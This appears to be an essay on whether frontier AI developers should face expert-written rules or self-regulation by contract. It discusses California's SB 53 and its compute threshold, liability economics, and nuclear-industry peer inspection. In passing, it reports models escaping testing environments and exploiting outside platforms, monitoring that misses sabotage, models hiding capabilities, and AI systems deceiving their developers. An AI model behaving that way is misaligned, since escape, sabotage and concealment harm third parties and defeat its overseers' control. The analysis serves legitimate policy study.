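# Expert Rules or Self-Regulation by Contract for AI Developers

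## The question and the ways of making rules for AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems work under a mixture of laws, contracts, industry bodies and public promises, and researchers disagree about which of these to rely on most. In one approach, technical experts write rules that developers must obey. In the other, developers bind themselves through enforceable agreements, or through pledges and industry bodies they fund. Supporters of expert rules argue that specialists know things legislators do not. Supporters of self-regulation answer that a company loses much more than an official does by being wrong.

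A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a broad, adaptable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the first and later rounds of training (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, have heavier duties. Because fixed thresholds go out of date quickly, a state department must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

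Rules for frontier developers are a small part of AI law. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decision-making systems (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have statutes aimed at frontier developers (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

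### The harms at issue

Misuse is the most familiar harm. Someone with little training might get a model to guide them through making a pathogen, or use it to break into a hospital's computers. SB 53 covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form.

A model can also do damage that nobody asked for. Developers now deploy models as agents, which carry out many steps of a task without a person approving each one. SB 53 therefore covers cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight, conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which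 models got out of testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

SB 53 treats a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count. Most smaller harms remain a matter for ordinary law.

Many of the likely victims never bought anything from the developer, which matters a good deal for the choice of institution. A customer who dislikes a product can leave or bargain for better terms, but the owner of a server attacked by somebody else's model can do neither. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cybersecurity incidents, the main complaint in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) was that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.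 Those are allegations, and OpenAI is contesting a wider set of suits, but the economic point holds whoever wins. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, where market pressure adds to a seller's reasons for care, from non-product accidents, where it adds much less.

### Eight ways of making a rule

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese divides every regulation into four parts: a regulator, a target, a command and a consequence. His "regulator" both creates the rule and imposes the consequences, though he allows that two different bodies can do those jobs. With AI developers, different bodies often do, so it helps to ask of any arrangement who writes the rule, whom it binds, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

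A legislature writes a **statute**, which binds everyone who fits its definitions, whether or not they agreed to it. Prosecutors or a named agency check compliance, and a court imposes the penalty. Under California's SB 53, only the state Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

An agency writes an **agency rule** under a power granted by statute, and the rule binds the companies that the statute lets the agency regulate. The agency's own staff inspect, and a company that breaks the rule can be fined, ordered to stop or stripped of its license. The attraction is that specialists can revise the rule without waiting for a new law. An early draft of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. But according to the California Assembly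 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature in order to address opponents' concerns. By contrast, a proposed California initiative would create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

A committee at a standards body writes a **technical standard**, which binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. Certifiers check companies that request it, and a company that fails is denied a certificate or loses the one it has, and faces any other consequences set by the law or contract. The International Organization for Standardization works this way. SB 53 connects to such standards only loosely, by requiring a large developer to describe how it approaches building them into its own safety rules.

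A **self-regulatory organization** writes rules for the members who fund it, usually under a government agency's oversight. Its own inspectors check compliance, and it can fine or expel members who break the rules. Expulsion puts a firm out of business if it cannot trade without membership. The main practical argument for such bodies is that they can inspect a larger share of firms. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, reports that the National Association of Securities Dealers inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the federal securities regulator inspected 5.5 percent of non-member dealers in 1969. The years and the firms differ, and the figures don't measure how thorough the inspections were, but the gap is large.

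In an **audit**, an external auditor checks a developer against a rule or promise that someone else wrote, and that applies to the developer because of a law, a contract or the developer's own choice. Whoever wrote the rule or promise also sets the consequences of a bad finding, which may be nothing beyond embarrassment. An audit is only as demanding as the rule or promise it checks. California has begun to address who may conduct audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a bill, since signed, to enroll AI auditors with the state and set minimum standards for them. An earlier proposal, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have had a state commission write the criteria that auditors apply, with one set for legal compliance and a stricter set for developers who wanted to go beyond it.

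An insurer writes an **insurance condition**, which binds the company that buys the policy. The insurer monitors the buyer and investigates claims, and if the buyer breaches the condition, the insurer can raise the premium, refuse a claim or withdraw the cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, lists measures an insurer might demand, including documentation of models, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and a plan for incidents. Insurance conditions do not apply to companies that buy no cover or to losses that no insurer will take on. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes. It finds that insurers now expressly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave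 it unclear whether still others are covered.

A **contract** binds only its parties, who either write it together or agree to terms that one of them wrote. Each party monitors the other, and a breach can lead to damages, a loss in arbitration or the end of the deal. An outsider whom the developer injures may have a claim under ordinary liability law but generally cannot enforce the contract. Contracts can also hinder safety, and SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using them to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

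A company writes a **pledge** itself or signs one that a government has drafted, and the pledge binds only that company. Outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping it without the company's cooperation, and breaking it damages the company's reputation. A false public promise can also become a legal problem, because laws against deception apply to what companies tell customers and investors.

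### Who writes the rule and what makes it binding

Choosing between expert rules and self-regulation by contract involves deciding who writes the rules and what makes developers follow them. Either decision can change without the other.

The word "self-regulation" tends to obscure the difference between rules that are legally enforceable and rules that are not. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) applies it both to firms that police one another without any law and to private rules that the state enforces. A Carnegie Endowment study uses it for rules that companies design and enforce themselves, and adds that written agreements between companies may support those rules. A promise on a website and a contract that a court will enforce both count as self-regulation under that definition.

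Braithwaite, a criminologist, worked out the most developed scheme for combining privately written rules with government enforcement. The government orders each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the draft or sends it back as too weak, and it may not approve anything below the legislature's minimum standards. The company then pays for its own inspection unit, and government inspectors mostly check whether that unit is independent and tough. If managers overrule the unit, its director must tell the agency or face criminal charges. Breaking the company's own rules is an offense. Braithwaite designed the scheme this way because companies may be better able than governments to police themselves, but no more willing. Later scholars reached similar ideas under other names, and *Management-Based Regulation* treats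 the term in its title as another name for much the same thing.

SB 53 has part of this design. A large frontier developer must write, publish and obey a safety framework, a document that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Failure to follow the framework can bring the $1 million penalty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design the safeguards because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies verify what the companies claim. The law lacks Braithwaite's approval stage, so no official can return a weak framework for revision. The developer picks its own danger thresholds and can change the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than a less careful rival that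 promises little. California's November 2026 recommendations would close that gap by having the state set baseline standards for every company.

Specialists can also write a rule that gets its force from a private agreement. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup where Trout works, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass an audit against the standard could get better insurance terms. Kvist was describing his own company's product, but the example shows how insurance can give developers a financial reason to follow an expert rule without legislation.

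| Who writes it | Only reputation behind it | A contract behind it | Public law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | A safety framework published before SB 53 took effect in 2026 | A security promise in a sales agreement | A safety framework under SB 53 |
| Outside experts | A technical standard that nobody has adopted | An insurer's standard as a condition of cover | A technical standard that a statute makes compulsory |
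| Officials | Voluntary government guidance | Terms in a government purchase | An agency rule |

Technical experts are not separate from the industry either, so calling a rule "expert" does not establish who was paying the expert. One person who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California agency that receives reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI.

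### The main positions

The case for an expert agency goes back at least to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), which proposed that legislators set principles, a specialist agency turn these into specific rules, and courts assign responsibility after an accident. Makers of systems the agency had certified would face limited liability, while makers of uncertified systems would have to pay for harm even without proof of fault.

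Advocates of supervised self-regulation would let companies write the specific rules and have government enforce them. John Bailey takes a version of this view for AEI, a Washington think tank, arguing that the technology moves too fast for detailed prescriptions.

Supporters of private verification want independent firms to check AI developers, either under public licenses or under pressure from insurers. Kvist argues for relying on insurers because he thinks government rules are hard to get right and voluntary commitments are already weakening.

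Others would rely on contract and liability alone. *Regulation Without the State* (Blundell and Robinson, 2016) makes the general case for voluntary regulation over government regulation, with private insurers doing some of a regulator's work. It is not about AI, and its argument is strongest where the people at risk are also parties to the contract.

The last position is more about values than technique. In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, Wong accepts that self-regulation can be quick and inventive, but argues that words such as "fair" and "responsible" involve contested ethical choices that companies should not make for everyone else. She also warns that governments may later copy industry's rules into law, along with their writers' priorities. Her objection applies almost as well to an unelected expert committee as to a company, and people who accept it can still want engineers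 to design the tests.

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. On September 29, 2026, exactly a year after California enacted SB 53, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

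## The two arguments: who knows more and who has more reason to get it right

A legislator who wants to stop AI models from helping someone make a pathogen has to decide what to test for, how hard testers should push a model and what result is too dangerous. Few legislators can do that. Customers are not much better off, because they see how a model answers their own requests but have no easy way to learn what it would do for an attacker. Courts learn about a system after it has hurt someone, usually from expert witnesses whom the two sides pay. The case for expert rules is that specialists can settle such questions in advance and for every developer at once.

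Experts who inspect several companies also learn things that no single company knows. If one developer finds that its monitoring software misses a certain kind of sabotage, it has little reason to tell its rivals and may prefer that nobody hear of it. An agency that gets reports from every developer can notice the pattern and change the rule for everyone. This is probably the best reason for a central body of specialists, because it holds even if every company employs better engineers than the government does.

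But "expert" covers several kinds of knowledge. The Governor of California names four people who advised on the state's November 2026 recommendations. One was the first White House chief digital officer and an early product leader at Google and Twitter. Another once ran the White House science office. The other two are professors, one working on AI alignment and the design of legal systems, the other on the governance of science and technology. They know a great deal about institutions, but none of the descriptions mentions training a frontier model. Such a group is better placed to judge who should inspect a developer than to choose a test that would catch a model hiding what it can do.

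### Knowledge that stays inside the companies

The usual reply starts from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek against central planning. Hayek argued that planners can collect scientific knowledge, but that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle this week. That knowledge is scattered among the people who use it, and much of it never reaches a planner's statistics. Later writers use the term "tacit knowledge" for the part that people can use but cannot easily write down.

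Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the local, changing information that detailed rules need, so they guess where the technology is going and write rules before the questions are settled. He would rely on the general law of contract, fraud and injury, which judges extend case by case.

Disclosure laws can make developers reveal what they keep secret, but not what they know only tacitly. An engineer who has watched fifty training runs go wrong may sense trouble in the next one without being able to state a rule for it. But a company can write down how much computing power it used or how many of its agents' actions went unreviewed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI labs, then publishes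 figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If that works, the evaluators will learn some of what the company knows tacitly too.

The economist Roland Fryer argued in a March 2026 newspaper column, summarized in aritang's *WSJ Opinion*, that companies can be ignorant too. A start-up may still be learning how its own system behaves, so a regulator cannot find out how dangerous the system is just by asking. Fryer advises designing rules that give companies a reason to reveal what they know, on the assumption that regulators will never be fully informed.

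Hayek's argument also depends on prices to coordinate scattered knowledge. When tin is scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing the reason for the shortage. But a developer faces no price for the harm its model would do by attacking a stranger's server, unless a court or a tax creates one. So the knowledge argument is a good reason to let developers choose their methods, but not to let them decide how much risk other people should bear.

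### The computing threshold in California's law

California's SB 53 offers a fair test of the knowledge argument because the law depends on one technical number, a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below the threshold. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

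Kaplan's figure for Anthropic apparently includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), which the law, in AGORA's copy, also counts toward the threshold. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company clarified on social media that it includes training after the first stage. So the two numbers are comparable. The statute does not mention computing used for a large model that produces training material for a smaller one, which could be another way to stay under the threshold.

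None of this exempts Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the threshold, and a reply to backslashN's post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed it. But the law's main duties apply only to frontier models. The developer's safety framework has to cover them, and it must publish a transparency report when it releases one. It must report a serious incident if a frontier model was involved, and is only encouraged to report it otherwise. A company can therefore be subject to SB 53 while almost none of the law applies to its most widely used product.

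IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that computing tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders assume, because much recent progress came from better algorithms. Anthropic had called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also blamed sole reliance on the threshold for the law's failure to cover the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported the gap in September. A lower threshold might not have closed it, because SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A break-in that injures nobody counts only if it does catastrophic damage or if the model deceives its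 own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

Critics of expert rules can fairly cite all this. The people who drafted the threshold did not know how much computing the best models would need, and a company did. Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If, for illustration, developers needed a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, roughly the new threshold that Anthropic proposes, and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2029.

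SB 53's threshold became outdated partly because politicians had removed the experts' means of updating it. Earlier versions of the bill also covered some models below the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of those models among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, along with dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope was also removed, so any change has to go back through the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A specialist agency could have changed the threshold in mid-2026, when Anthropic first asked for it.

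Secrecy explains much of the rest. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the amount of computing used to train it, the one figure that determines whether the law applies. Developers normally keep that figure from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing it had a disadvantage. The public learned it fourteen months after the law passed, because one company chose to disclose it. The state would have learned it much sooner if developers had been required to report training totals confidentially.

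Measures other than computing have their own problems. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending thresholds of at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on one model. Accountants can check spending, but it changes with the price of chips. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on how far they advance. Loss predicts a model's strength better than a count of operations does, but it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds, and labs rarely publish it. Computing thresholds still appeal to lawmakers because a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply.

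### What officials lose by being wrong

Even a well-informed official may have little reason to use that information well. If an engineer at a developer picks a bad safeguard, the company can lose customers, lawsuits and market value, while an official who writes a bad rule usually keeps the same salary.

Drug approval is the classic example of how this affects decisions. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and legislators hold hearings, but if it delays a good drug for two years, most of the patients who would have lived never find out. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for one more trial. Public pressure can counter this bias. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists drew attention to the harm caused by delay and pushed American regulators to move faster. In AI, those who lose from delay include some of the richest companies in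 the world, and they noticed SB 53 early enough to get it narrowed. A regulator of frontier developers would therefore hear about lost benefits far more often than a drug regulator did in the 1960s.

In *Explaining Regulation*, the economist Robin Hanson gave a different account of blame, based on the Covid-19 pandemic. He argued that commentators punish private actors for choices that turn out badly but give them no extra reward for choices that turn out well. Commentators neither punish nor reward officials who follow fashionable advice, because everyone then accepts that the outcome was uncertain. Companies may therefore prefer that officials decide, even if officials decide worse. This does not fit easily with the drug story, in which officials are too cautious because they fear blame, whereas Hanson's account implies that they will be careless. A critic who uses both accounts should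 say which kind of agency is likely to make which mistake.

In June 2026 Hanson made a broader, evolutionary argument. Companies, governments and cultures all change by trying things and keeping what works, but at very different speeds: a badly run company goes bankrupt, while a badly run agency can last for decades. If they all influenced each other equally, those that adapt quickly would tend to reshape those that adapt slowly. In practice, governments steer markets, and people condemn business influence on government as corruption. Hanson thinks this arrangement arose because wars favored large states that could tax and conscript, and because courts worked better when the parties to a dispute could not sway them. On this account, government regulation did not arise because it solved problems well, and Hanson expects most specific rules to do worse than private alternatives would.

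This explains why an agency might lag behind the companies it oversees, but not why the companies' adaptations would benefit anyone else. Companies adapt to what earns revenue, so if releasing models early earns more, companies that adapt quickly will release them early. Hanson's verdict on "most" rules also rests on judgment, because he offers a theory of where regulation came from and does not compare regulated industries with unregulated ones.

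Hanson's own alternative also needs some law. When the White House asked the public for advice on AI policy, he recommended doing nothing special and leaving harms to ordinary liability. He thinks government works best where citizens have long experience and can see the results, as with water and roads, and they don't yet have either with AI. But his recommendation was partly tactical, because he expected officials to reduce any answer to a yes or no on whether AI was a problem. He believes two special measures would beat doing nothing: insurance against job losses from automation, and "foom liability", named after slang for an AI system's sudden runaway improvement. Under foom liability, a developer whose system causes a modest harm pays damages that multiply with each warning sign present, such as deception or theft by the system. This makes the developer pay for a near miss while it still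 has the money. If each sign doubled the damages, a $100 million harm with three signs would cost the developer $800 million.

### Regulatory capture

Regulators with weak incentives to get rules right can be swayed by others who offer them stronger ones. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will pay for lobbyists, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Stigler looked for this pattern in American truck weight limits and occupational licensing, where rules that officials defended as protecting the public also kept competitors out.

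Capture can thus produce rules that are too weak, or rules that are too burdensome for newcomers. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is unlikely to be an example of the second kind, because the proposal concerns large developers, and McCandlish said that it would probably bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals'. He admitted, though, that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' training data.

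It is hard to say how common capture is. *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, describes a large body of theory and much less evidence. Even the effects of the revolving door between agencies and industry are uncertain. An official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on a future employer, or may enforce the rules with visible skill to show that they are worth a high salary. This matters for AI because the quickest way for a government to acquire tacit knowledge is to hire people from frontier developers. An agency that bans such hires protects its independence but has less of that knowledge.

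Capture is also a weaker argument for self-regulation than its supporters tend to assume. A private rulebook that the industry writes and pays for starts out under industry control. A captured agency can be worse than that, since it can use the state's power against newcomers and lend official approval to poor practice. But the sensible comparison is between two imperfect bodies. Zhang

*Nirvana AI Governance and the Fallacies* (2025) criticizes people who notice the profit motive in companies but overlook the failings of governments. Comparing a captured agency with an ideal contract is the same mistake in reverse.

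### When a company's incentives point the wrong way

A developer loses more than an official when something goes wrong, but it also gains more from taking the risk. If a company keeps all the profit from an early release and bears a tenth of the possible harm, it has a strong incentive to release too early. Better engineers do not correct this, because they will pursue the same goal more effectively.

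Liability law is supposed to correct this by making the company pay. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; final version 1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions that determine whether it can. These conditions have framed much of the debate since.

The first condition is knowledge. Liability works better where companies understand a risk and its remedies better than a regulator does, because it lets them choose the precautions. Administrative cost usually favors liability too, since courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid even when there is none. The remaining two conditions favor regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or it may never face a suit because victims cannot trace the harm, wait too long to sue, or each lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

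This inability to pay is called the judgment-proof problem. A company with $20 billion loses everything in a $20 billion disaster and can lose no more in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the last $80 billion of harm. The problem varies among frontier developers, since Google could pay far more than a start-up, but some harms SB 53 addresses could exceed any company's means.

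Whether Shavell's conditions favor liability for frontier AI depends on the type of harm. Liability is reasonably suited to a faulty product that loses a customer's data, because the customer knows who supplied it and the supplier can pay. An engineered pathogen is close to the worst case for liability, because investigators might never learn which model helped, the criminal who used it would have no money, and the developer could not cover the damage. The cost of administering rules also matters less than usual, because there are few frontier developers to inspect. Knowledge is the only condition that clearly favors the companies for both harms, and disclosure rules could require them to share the part they keep secret.

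In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed that using both tools is generally best, because regulators err when they cannot see each company's risk, and liability falls short when companies escape suit or cannot pay. With both in place, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would alone. The standard requires some precaution from companies that liability would not deter, while liability gives riskier companies a reason to do more than the standard requires.

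### Polish and Czech securities markets

*Coase versus the Coasians* (2001), by Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer, provides evidence on motivated regulators by comparing the stock markets that Poland and the Czech Republic built after communism. Followers of the economist Ronald Coase had argued that private contracts and ordinary courts could protect investors without a special regulator. The comparison tests that claim because both countries had inexperienced courts, but only Poland had a strict regulator.

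Poland required companies to disclose a lot and gave an independent securities commission the power to license and discipline the firms that traded shares. The Czech government quickly handed out shares in a great many companies, wrote lighter rules and left supervision to the finance ministry for most of the 1990s. Czech insiders then harmed small shareholders by stripping assets out of companies, so often that the practice got a name, tunneling. Poland's market grew and new companies raised money there, while the Czech market stagnated.

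Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer offer an explanation based on incentives. A judge gains little from spending months on a complicated fraud case, and may instead dismiss it or defer to the letter of a contract. A government can give a regulator a single mission and reward it for finding violations. These rewards can also make the regulator overzealous, so the approach suits places where too little enforcement is the bigger danger.

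Two countries are a small sample, and they differed in how they privatized companies as well as in how they supervised them. American courts are also much stronger than Czech courts were in 1993, which weakens the parallel with California. Still, the finding counts against the view that officials never have a reason to do the job well. It also counts against relying on contract, even in a setting that should have suited it, since shareholders at least have a legal relationship with the company that cheats them, while the owner of a server attacked by somebody else's model has none with the model's developer.

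### A worked illustration

A small model with invented numbers puts knowledge and incentives on the same scale.

Suppose a developer's system has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costs $0.5 billion a year whether or not it works. If it works, it cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces expected harm by $1 billion a year, twice the cost of the safeguard.

If a regulator mandates a safeguard that works with probability *q*, the mandate saves *q* × $1 billion on average and costs $0.5 billion, so it pays when *q* is above 0.5. The company may know exactly which safeguard works, but its decision also depends on how much of the saving it receives. If the company and those it must answer to bear a share *s* of the harm, the safeguard is worth *s* × $1 billion to them, and the company buys it unprompted only when *s* is above 0.5. With $20 billion of assets and full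 legal liability, *s* is 0.2, so the company would be spending $0.5 billion to save itself $0.2 billion.

| Situation | Number to compare with 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A careful regulator is right 70% of the time | *q* = 0.7 | The mandate gains $0.2bn a year on average |
| A regulator with little at stake is right 40% of the time | *q* = 0.4 | The mandate loses $0.1bn a year on average |
| The company has $20bn and victims always win | *s* = 0.2 | The company does not buy |
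| Victims win only half the time | *s* = 0.1 | The company does not buy |
| An insurer adds $20bn of cover and prices it by risk | *s* = 0.4 | The company does not buy |
| Four rivals each agree to pay up to $10bn of the harm | *s* = 0.6 | The group has reason to insist on the safeguard |

Weak incentives for officials lower *q*. An official who gains nothing from being right may copy last year's rule or skip the expensive test, and one captured by the industry may choose whatever safeguard the industry finds convenient. *q* also falls over time. Suppose a mandated safeguard works for two years, until models change, but the rule stays in force for five. Society gains $0.5 billion in each of the first two years and loses $0.5 billion in each of the next three, for a net loss of $0.5 billion.

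Contracts raise *s* by adding people who would lose money and can act to prevent the loss. The insurer in the table charges $0.2 billion more each year if the company goes without the safeguard, which helps but is not enough. The rivals' agreement works only if they have a reason to sign it and can inspect the company and force it to act. If customers stood to suffer $35 billion of the harm and bargained for protection, their share and the company's $20 billion would bring *s* to 0.55, but customers add almost nothing if nearly all the victims are people who have no dealings with the company.

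The size of the harm matters more than its average cost, so the same company can be trusted to prevent a frequent, moderate harm but not a rare, enormous one. Suppose instead that the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 20% to 10%. It still saves $1 billion a year on average, but now the company can pay for the whole harm, so *s* is 1 and it buys the safeguard without any rule.

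A mandate also needs a penalty. Ignoring the rule saves the company $0.5 billion and adds $0.2 billion to its own expected losses, so the expected penalty has to exceed the $0.3 billion difference. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove more than 300 violations a year, leaving aside the damage to the company's reputation.

The hardest case is when both numbers are below 0.5, so the regulator would probably choose badly and the company would not choose at all. Ziosi and colleagues call the real-world version of this an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench a bad policy and waiting leaves people exposed. In the model, a regulator with *q* at 0.4 that imposes a five-year rule now loses $0.5 billion on average. If it spends the first year forcing disclosures and testing models, and *q* rises to 0.8, the remaining four years gain $1.2 billion.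 In this calculation, a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. People who would pay double to avoid the catastrophe should accept a mandate once *q* passes 0.25, so they should already accept one from a regulator that is right 40% of the time.

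## Three industries that policed themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and clothing

American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and international clothing brands each took up self-regulation after a disaster damaged their whole industry's reputation. In each case companies helped to write the rules and paid for the system, but the means of enforcement differed greatly. A federal regulator and a shared insurer backed the nuclear utilities' rules. The chemical companies relied on little more than one another's disapproval, while the clothing brands signed a contract that trade unions could enforce. For each industry, this section therefore examines who wrote the rules, whom they bound, who checked compliance and what happened to companies that broke them.

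### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own. Two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every company authorized to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

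Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over a hundred interviews, is the best-known account of what followed the accident. Officials told him that before it, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the utilities saw that a second accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them. The careful companies were hostages of the careless ones, so they had a reason to interfere in how other companies ran their plants.

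INPO writes the standards, with advice from the utilities. The standards describe good operation in broad terms and often require more than federal law does. They bind only INPO's members, which include all the operators. Utility executives make up INPO's board (12 chief executives and two presidents in 2007), so the industry governs the body that inspects it.

After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for at least a year and a half, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site watching the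 staff work, and a week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which government agencies usually cannot do. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

INPO also monitors plants between visits. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) describes monthly data on components, power output and events, which companies can use to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry.

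The best-known part of the system is the grading. Since the 1980s INPO has given each plant an overall assessment, which became a number from 1 (excellent) to 5. Once a year INPO's president shows the chief executives every site's grade at a private meeting. When the National Commission examined the system, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 by name and did not mention the rest.

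Industry leaders tend to credit this peer pressure. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of one large utility said the involvement of chief executives was the key to INPO's success, and the article ranked it above federal authority and costly penalties. But a bad grade also costs money. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants, decontamination and interruptions to power supply. The insurer can look at the grades in INPO's office, and it charges well-graded plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the two would probably soon discuss removing its cover. No utility has tried to leave, and INPO has never suspended a member, though its rules allow it to.

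The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, stands behind both. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, but it encourages utilities to let federal inspectors read them on site. It meets the agency four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. If INPO learns that a utility has not reported a defect that federal rules require it to report, INPO must make sure the defect is reported.

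### The shutdown at Peach Bottom

Both the private and public parts of this system were involved at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, met the company's officials and wrote increasingly blunt letters. A timeline from the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert records 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving personnel. It also quotes a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned that performance would not improve until the recipient personally acknowledged the need for change.

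On March 31, 1987, more than two years after the first of these reports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, which a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

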